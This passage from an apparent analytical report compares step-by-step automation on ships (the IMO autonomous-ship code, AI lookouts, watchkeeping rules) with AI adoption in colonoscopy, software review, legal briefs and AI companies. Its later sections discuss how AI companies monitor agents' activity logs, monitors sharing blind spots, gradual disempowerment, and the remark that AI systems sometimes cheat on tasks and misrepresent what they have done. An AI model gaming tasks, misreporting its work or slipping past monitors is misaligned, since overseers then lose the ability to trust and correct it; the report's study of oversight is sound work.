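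A centre may run several ships, but it then needs a separate crewing document for each ship and a combined watchkeeping plan, which every flag state involved must approve. The code gives adding a second ship as an example of a change that may require a review of the approval. It sets no maximum number of ships for one operator.

### What the code leaves open

The code does not allocate legal liability for accidents. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, distinguishes that liability from the master's responsibility for operating the ship and the duty of software makers to keep their work traceable. The code deals only with the last two. Companies that develop, deploy or operate the software should make it auditable and traceable to them.

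LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026), from Liberia's ship registry, reports that in April 2026 IMO's Legal Committee declined to set up a working group on autonomous ships for its next session because it thought this premature while the code was unfinished. Older rules therefore still apply, and they don't fit software well. In the *Muncaster Castle* case, the shipowner was liable to cargo owners for the carelessness of a repair firm's fitter. By analogy, an owner would probably be liable for a faulty update that a supplier installed before the ship sailed. A hidden fault in software delivered with the ship looks more like a builder's defect, for which the owner is generally not liable.

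Hill Dickinson expects that claimants may also pursue software developers and the operators of remote centres, and that shipping companies may settle some of these questions in their contracts. A developer might have more to lose than an owner, because the 1976 convention allows a cap on payments by owners, charterers, managers, operators and people for whose conduct the owner is responsible, and a developer may not fall into any of those groups.

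Several questions about people also remain:

- **Delegation.** The committee saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on which duties a master may hand to others.
- **Centres abroad.** IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* lists centres outside the flag state among the issues to consider. The flag state must certify each centre for each of its ships, but the centre may be in a country where it has no inspectors.
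- **Working conditions.** A draft paper published by the Council of the EU records an agreement that labour and social questions about remote operators belong to the International Labour Organization.
- **Rescue.** Masters must help people in distress at sea. The International Maritime Rescue Federation has said that the code does not settle how a ship without a crew would do this, according to Hill Dickinson.

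### AI beside an ordinary crew

Few merchant ships sail without a crew, but several kinds of AI are sold for crewed ships. Camera-based lookout systems, such as Orca AI's, use software trained to recognise vessels and other objects in daylight and thermal images. They combine the images with radar and the positions other ships broadcast, then alert the officer to anything that looks dangerous. They are most useful for finding small boats that don't broadcast their position and show up poorly on radar.

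Collision-avoidance software predicts how close other vessels will pass and suggests a change of course or speed that fits the collision rules. Integrated bridges have steered ships along planned routes automatically since the 1980s. Newer systems, such as those from Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, can also control speed and steer around traffic. An officer who follows a suggestion still makes the decision, but when the system itself steers around traffic, the officer has to notice its mistakes.

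In 2022 Avikus announced that its software had navigated the gas carrier *Prism Courage* for about half of a voyage from Texas to South Korea and had avoided collisions about 100 times. This is fair evidence that the software could run for weeks on a working ship, but not that it made the ship safer, because the officers on watch would presumably have avoided most or all of those collisions too.

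Independent evidence on AI lookouts is scarce. A useful test would send ships through the same waters with a separate record of every vessel present, then count what the software missed, what the people missed and, most importantly, what both missed. In an invented example, an officer and a human lookout together miss 20 of every 1,000 vessels that matter, and an AI lookout misses 10. If the misses were unrelated, the people and the software would both miss only 0.2 in 1,000. Fog and spray hide vessels from both cameras and people, so the figure would be higher, perhaps 3. Adding the AI lookout would then cut the misses from 20 to 3 in 1,000, provided that the people kept looking as carefully as before.

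### Why the bridge is harder to leave than the engine room

Classification societies often give the notation E0 to ships that can run with an unattended engine room. Engineers have therefore used B0 for a bridge left unattended for set periods. The German research project B ZERO worked towards a bridge that could be unattended for eight hours at a stretch.

No binding international rule allows an ordinary ship to sail with everyone on board asleep. A classification society can certify the navigation equipment, but it cannot waive the watchkeeping rules. A flag state can issue a provisional certificate under the 2026 code for trials in a set area over a set period, and it can accept a watch kept from ashore. But the code still calls for an "appropriate and effective watch", so it does not allow a ship to sail with no one on watch.

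| | Unattended engine room | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding SOLAS rules since 1984 | Voluntary code since July 2026 |
| Person responsible | Duty engineer on call, who may be asleep | Officer present on the bridge, or a remote operator on watch under the code |
| Safety standard | As safe as a staffed engine room | The level expected of a conventional ship |
| If the system cannot cope | Standby machinery starts, or the affected part shuts down | The ship enters a "fallback state" chosen in advance |
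| Proof before approval | In the 1969 American scheme, a period of proven operation with Coast Guard observers on board | Risk assessment, tests of each system and a full-scale trial |

The difference is partly time. The engine-room rules work because most faults leave minutes for an engineer to arrive, or else the machinery can stop itself. When two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by half a mile a minute. The officer has 12 minutes if the AI lookout recognises the other ship at six miles, but only four if it does so at two miles, and someone woken in a cabin would spend part of that reaching the bridge and adjusting to the dark. Stopping may not help, because a ship stopped in a traffic lane is a danger to the ships behind it.

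An engine crew deals only with the ship's own machinery, while a bridge team must also respond to other people's decisions. The bridge is most likely to become safe to leave unattended in open ocean with little traffic, where a human watchkeeper has the least to do.

### One ship, three small changes

Suppose a container ship has one officer and one seaman on the bridge at night. The owner installs an AI lookout. Months later the seaman stops standing night watches, and eventually the officer starts doing paperwork while the AI keeps lookout. The table shows how the rules would probably treat each change.

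| Change | The autonomous-ship code | The ship's crewing document | Watchkeeping rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lookout added | Probably does not apply | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Seaman leaves the bridge at night | Could apply if the flag state agrees | Unchanged while the seaman stays in the crew | Broken, unless the flag state has authorised another arrangement |
| Officer does paperwork | Could apply, but the officer would still have to be ready to take over | Unchanged | Broken if the work interferes with the lookout |

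Adding the AI lookout changes almost none of the formal requirements. While two people are still keeping watch, the flag state has no reason to consider the existing rules insufficient, though the company would have to train the officers under its safety management system. The alerts also become evidence, so an officer who ignores one will find it harder to claim that the other vessel was invisible. In time, failing to install the equipment might count against an owner, because Judge Hand's reasoning about radio receivers applies well to a cheap, reliable device that gives the crew information without replacing anyone.

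Removing the seaman from the night watch is the clearest breach of existing law, because the STCW Code allows a lone lookout only in daylight. The new code could apply, since software would be replacing a crew member's work. But the owner would need to persuade the flag state that the existing rule was impracticable or insufficient, and posting a seaman on the bridge is neither difficult nor unsafe. Even if the flag state agreed, a voluntary code does not by itself override a binding convention.

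The crewing document would not show the change, since it gives the number and qualifications of the crew but not where each of them is at night. If the seaman now paints the deck by day and sleeps at night, the ship still has the required crew. The owner would need a new document only to remove the seaman's post altogether. By then the owner could point to months of uneventful nights without a lookout, although serious accidents are so rare that this would prove little.

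The paperwork is even harder to detect, because no survey or inspection is likely to catch an officer filling in a form at sea. The officer is now the only human lookout, and a lookout may not take on duties that could interfere with the task. The owner of a ship that its flag state has approved under the new code should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment when the ship's approved way of operating changes, but an owner who never applied for approval would face no such review.

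Accountability would depend on who sent the seaman to other work. If the company did so through its procedures, a cargo owner could argue after a collision that the ship was unseaworthy when it sailed. If the master did so informally, the company could call it a mistake in navigation, and a prosecutor would have a case against the master much like the one against Vladimir Motin.

The invented figures show why the owner might still think each change reasonable. With the seaman gone and the officer at a desk, the ship relies on the AI, which misses 10 vessels in 1,000. The original watch missed 20, so the ship is safer than before it had the equipment, but it misses more than three times as many vessels as when the AI and both people were keeping watch. If the AI missed 30 in 1,000, the ship would be less safe than at the start, and nothing in the table requires the owner to find out how many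 the AI misses.

### Who should watch whom

The argument for giving the monitoring to AI is that people do it badly. The MAIB has said so, and nearly nine in ten officers in the Odesa simulator did not notice until the last moment that they had lost their satellite position. A camera does not get bored on a night watch. On this view, insisting on a human lookout keeps a rule that crews already break, instead of using a device that would keep watch.

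The opposing fear is that the law will hold a master answerable for a machine the master cannot check. Neves da Luz calls it a "capability gap" when someone has a responsibility without the information, time or means to carry it out. Working from a late draft of the code, Friedman argued in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) that defining a system as autonomous contradicts requiring people to oversee it, and doubted whether a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under the code. Kei, a vice president of the classification society ABS, sees less of a conflict. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore.

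The two sides disagree mainly about checking the AI's work. When an AI lookout reports a vessel, the officer can easily check by looking in that direction, but when it reports nothing, the officer can confirm the sea is empty only by searching it, which is the work the machine was supposed to save. A right to override is little help, because the officer has to know something is wrong before using it. Neves da Luz suggests that the experience-building phase should study failed attempts to intervene as well as count voyages without accidents.

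Using an AI lookout to back up an officer who still keeps watch avoids much of this difficulty. The machine watches continuously, which people do badly, and the officer can catch some of what it fails to report. The evidence so far supports this use much better than it supports removing the human lookout. However, this arrangement saves the owner no wages, and the officer may still come to rely on the machine without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

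## What the shipping record suggests about adopting AI step by step

Ship automation put four things at risk: independent checks, practised skill, enough people to recover from a failure, and accountability that matched people's control. People in hospitals, software companies and law firms now share work with AI, and researchers and judges have begun to record what happens to each of these things.

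### Doctors' skill with the software switched off

None of the ship simulator experiments tested the same officers before and after years of automation, so none could show a decline in skill. A study of colonoscopy came closer to doing so. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the video while the doctor works. Researchers judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates have a lower risk of bowel cancer later.

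Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in August 2025. Using records from four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did.

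The drop is unlikely to be chance, but it may have causes other than the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that nobody assigned doctors or patients at random and that the study covered short periods in one country. Trends over time, seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could all have contributed. The mix matters because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds 31 per cent lower after the software arrived, but they could not adjust for whatever led doctors to use the software on some patients and not others.

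The doctors are more likely to have changed their habits than to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like, because three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget that. Budzyń and colleagues also suggested an effect on the doctors' behaviour. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues had found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was running. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the software's marks may search less thoroughly when there are none.

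A Norwegian trial tested whether the loss lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Poland, 2025 | Norway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
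| Colonoscopies | 1,443 | 5,013 |
| When doctors worked without AI | While still using it on other patients | After they had stopped using it |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4 and 22.4 per cent | 28.3 and 27.2 per cent |
| Inexperienced doctors, before and after | Not included | 31.9 and 36.3 per cent |

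While the software was on, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors' rate rose to 39.5 per cent, and the experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Once it was off, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that deskilling may disappear some time after people stop using the AI.

Their trial does not rule out a smaller loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group had almost a year and a half of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a decline. The software had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The two studies also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a fall of between 11 and 24 per cent in experienced doctors' odds of a detection would lie within the margin of error of both.

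A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not fall. An accompanying editorial was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but doctors tend to improve over three years anyway. Together, the studies are moderate evidence that experienced people can do worse without AI while they routinely use it, and weak evidence of any lasting loss. An officer who loses the satellite position in the middle of a watch is in the same situation as the Polish doctors, because the failure comes when the habit of relying on the technology is strongest.

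### Checking code that AI wrote

In most software companies, when a programmer writes a change to a product, a colleague reviews it before it goes in. AI has quickly changed how the code is written. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent a year later and 75 per cent by 2026, and human developers reviewed it. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, wrote that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

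The same thing happened elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that had just adopted AI with those that had not yet done so. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. This is fairly good evidence that reviewers were still checking the changes, but it does not show how many faults they missed.

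Other figures suggest that they missed more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Developers became more productive, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than productivity. Bugs per developer would rise even if quality stayed the same, because each developer produces more code. The rise in incidents per change is stronger evidence, although the data lack a comparison group and changes may also have become larger.

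Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's own research overall, and that people remained involved although AI was automating some components. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives figures from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company merged, but led only 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. People directed most of the remaining work more closely.

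That figure is compatible with another from Pistillo and colleagues, who estimate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside leading companies. The two figures count different things. If an engineer steers an agent through one code change that takes it 200 steps, the engineer has contributed to the change, though nobody may have looked at most of the steps. The smaller figure is about safety staff reading records of agents' activity for signs such as an attempt to get round a restriction. Neither figure measures whether the people involved would catch a serious mistake.

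Pistillo and colleagues describe Anthropic's safety checks, in which other AI systems read the records and flag roughly 100,000 a week. After further automatic filtering, people read about 50. The total is probably between 50 and 100 million records a week, so people read at most one in a million. This can be a sensible way to choose which 50 to read if the automatic monitors are good. But the monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot compared two positions that both came from the same compass and speed log.

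Apollo Research has tested some of the monitors by planting faults in real records and counting the misses. No company has published a similar test of its human reviewers. American airport security tests its screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. In 1988 the Coast Guard turned down a comparable test of ships' crews.

### Enough people for a bad day

Fifty readings a week may be enough when little is going wrong. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which would take reviewers 100 weeks at the normal rate. Reviewers would work faster in an emergency, and a company could call in engineers from other teams, but those engineers would have to understand the records before they could help.

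The one detailed timeline in the study comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after a person was involved. The crew of the *Dali* had a similar problem on a much shorter timescale.

A single incident that a company chose to disclose cannot show how well such teams usually recover. No one has published a comparison of large and small teams handling the same AI failure, and the equivalent comparison for ships is also missing. The evidence on incentives is better. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spent around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so every person who remains in the process visibly slows it down. Shipowners saw the wage bill and AI companies see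 the waiting time every day, but the benefit of keeping people is visible only when something fails.

One company has also reported that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Rebuilding a system by hand after a failure requires someone who knows how it worked. Even the *Viking Sky*'s engineers, working on their own plant, lost time over the order of the restart.

### Lawyers who answer for a chatbot

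Courts have dealt with AI accountability most directly when lawyers filed documents citing cases that did not exist. Chatbots can invent a plausible case name, court and quotation, and a busy lawyer may copy them into a brief.

The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), about a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, researched the brief with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without checking the cases it cited. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the two men at first stood by them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. But American court rules treat a signature as a promise that the signer has made reasonable inquiries, so LoDuca was responsible for the brief even though he had not used ChatGPT.

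An English High Court decision of June 2025 extended accountability beyond the person using the AI. In one of the two cases it covered, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps against such errors, and warned that judges would in future ask whether they had.

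A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one of them had added invented citations from ChatGPT. The other two had not used it, but had put their names to the filings without checking. The judge did not punish their firm, because it had acted reasonably to prevent this. The owners of the *CMA CGM Libra* also had good procedures and a careless officer, but the UK Supreme Court held them responsible for the ship's defective passage plan. Good procedures protected the law firm but not the shipowners, although the two decisions are not strictly comparable, because the Alabama judge was disciplining lawyers and the British judges were deciding who should bear a loss.

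These lawyers were not moral crumple zones, since each could have checked a citation in a legal database within minutes. Their control matched their accountability, and the sanctions were fair. Control and accountability match less well when the tool leaves something out. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief but can find a relevant case that the AI missed only by redoing the research, just as an officer can confirm that an AI lookout has missed nothing only by searching the sea. Judges seldom learn about omissions, so sanctions are poor evidence of how lawyers handle them.

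Senior staff at AI companies may be losing control over decisions for which they are still accountable. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, but AI agents now produce much of the test data and summarise and analyse the results that the staff read. The *Royal Majesty*'s master was in a similar position when he telephoned the bridge and received answers that all came from one GPS receiver. Nobody has documented an executive being misled in the same way, so for now this is only a risk that the shipping record suggests.

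### Losing influence by sensible steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry about small steps from single workplaces to whole societies. They observe that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being hard to do without.

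AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A firm replaces some staff because the software is cheaper, and its competitors follow to survive. Workers lose income and therefore have less influence as customers. A government that can tax automated firms and run its offices with AI depends less on its citizens' cooperation. Firms can then use their wealth to shape the laws and the media, which makes the next step in adopting AI easier. Each decision may be reasonable for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their future without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI, and that preventing this would take international coordination and much more research.

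*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism in this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Unemployed customers, angry voters or a financial crisis could interrupt that progress. Another objection is that if AI systems do what their users ask, people can use them to notice their loss of influence and organise against it. On this view, power would shift from most people to the owners of AI, which is a serious but different problem. Defenders of the argument can answer that owners under competitive pressure may not be free to choose either.

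A third reply is that institutions can refuse a step, and shipping gives some evidence for it. In the 1990s, governments reviewed trials in which one person kept watch alone at night, and they kept the rule requiring a second person. Because the rule was international, no owner could legally undercut another by dropping the lookout. Institutions can also reverse a step, as the US Navy did when it went back to physical throttles, though only after ten sailors had died. But the MAIB found that some ships broke the lookout rule, sailing at night with one person on the bridge while the log recorded two.

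The shipping record therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Kulveit and colleagues make. A crew's control over its ship can shrink through a series of approved changes without anyone deciding that it should. But the control that crews lost went mostly to owners, managers and equipment makers, people who had an interest in the ship arriving safely. The record provides no evidence on whether humanity as a whole could lose influence to its machines.

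### How far ships are a guide

Ship losses fell by about half while crews shrank, and the record contains no good evidence that step-by-step automation made shipping more dangerous overall. It does show new kinds of failure, and safeguards that stopped working without anyone noticing.

The most obvious difference is that AI is being adopted faster. Twenty years passed between the first American steamship with a reduced engine watch and the binding international rules for unattended engine rooms. Japan had time to try out a crew of 18 at sea before writing it into law. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent in 16 months, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). This pace makes the shipping lesson stronger, because regulators and employers have less time to find out what the removed person had been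 doing. Evidence also goes out of date sooner. The Norwegian trial, for example, ran from 2021 to 2025 on one version of one product. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the evaluation group METR, adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Speed also has an advantage, because losing a skill matters less if the machine soon becomes reliable enough that nobody needs the skill. Ships' officers spent decades with equipment that was reliable enough to trust but still failed at times, which is the worst combination for a person who has to take over. AI might pass through that stage faster in some kinds of work, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

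AI is also far more general than an autopilot. An autopilot that held a compass course could not check the chart or read the depth, so people kept those jobs. An AI system can write code, review it and summarise the review for a manager. The comparison with shipping is weaker where a second AI system may catch errors that a tired person would miss, and stronger where the systems make the same errors, because then the work and all the checks can fail together. Unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver, AI systems can also be rewarded for looking right, and they sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done.

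Navigators could check their position against a second radio system, a depth sounder, buoys and the view from the window. Whether people using AI have similar checks depends on the work. Programmers can run tests, pathologists can examine what a doctor removes, and lawyers can search their databases, so in those fields the problem is getting people to use the checks they have. No independent check can confirm that a research plan was the best one available or that a summary left out nothing important. The shipping record is a stronger warning for that kind of judgement, because even officers who had a second instrument beside the first did not look at it.

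Shipping and AI differ greatly in how accidents are investigated. Flag states have a legal duty to investigate the worst casualties, and we know about the chirp, the flushing pump and the missing watch vector only because of their reports. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose, and each uses its own measures. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment of a company so far, the company redacted most of the decisive evidence. Without investigators, an industry can repeat its past accidents. Shipping's system has gaps too, since European authorities investigate only about 4 per cent of reported accidents.

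If companies allowed it, AI failures would be easier to investigate than ship groundings in one respect, because they can be rerun. Companies can store every step an agent took and repeat the task with one thing changed.

The comparison with shipping is weakest where people can undo a mistake. An engineer can withdraw a faulty code change, and a judge who cannot find a cited case can ask for a copy. Bainbridge accepted that people can take over safely when they have time to work out what is wrong, and in much office work with AI they have days. They have far less time when an agent is acting on live systems, and a model cannot be recalled once its weights are released for anyone to download. In these cases, the comparison with a ship between two jetties is reasonable.
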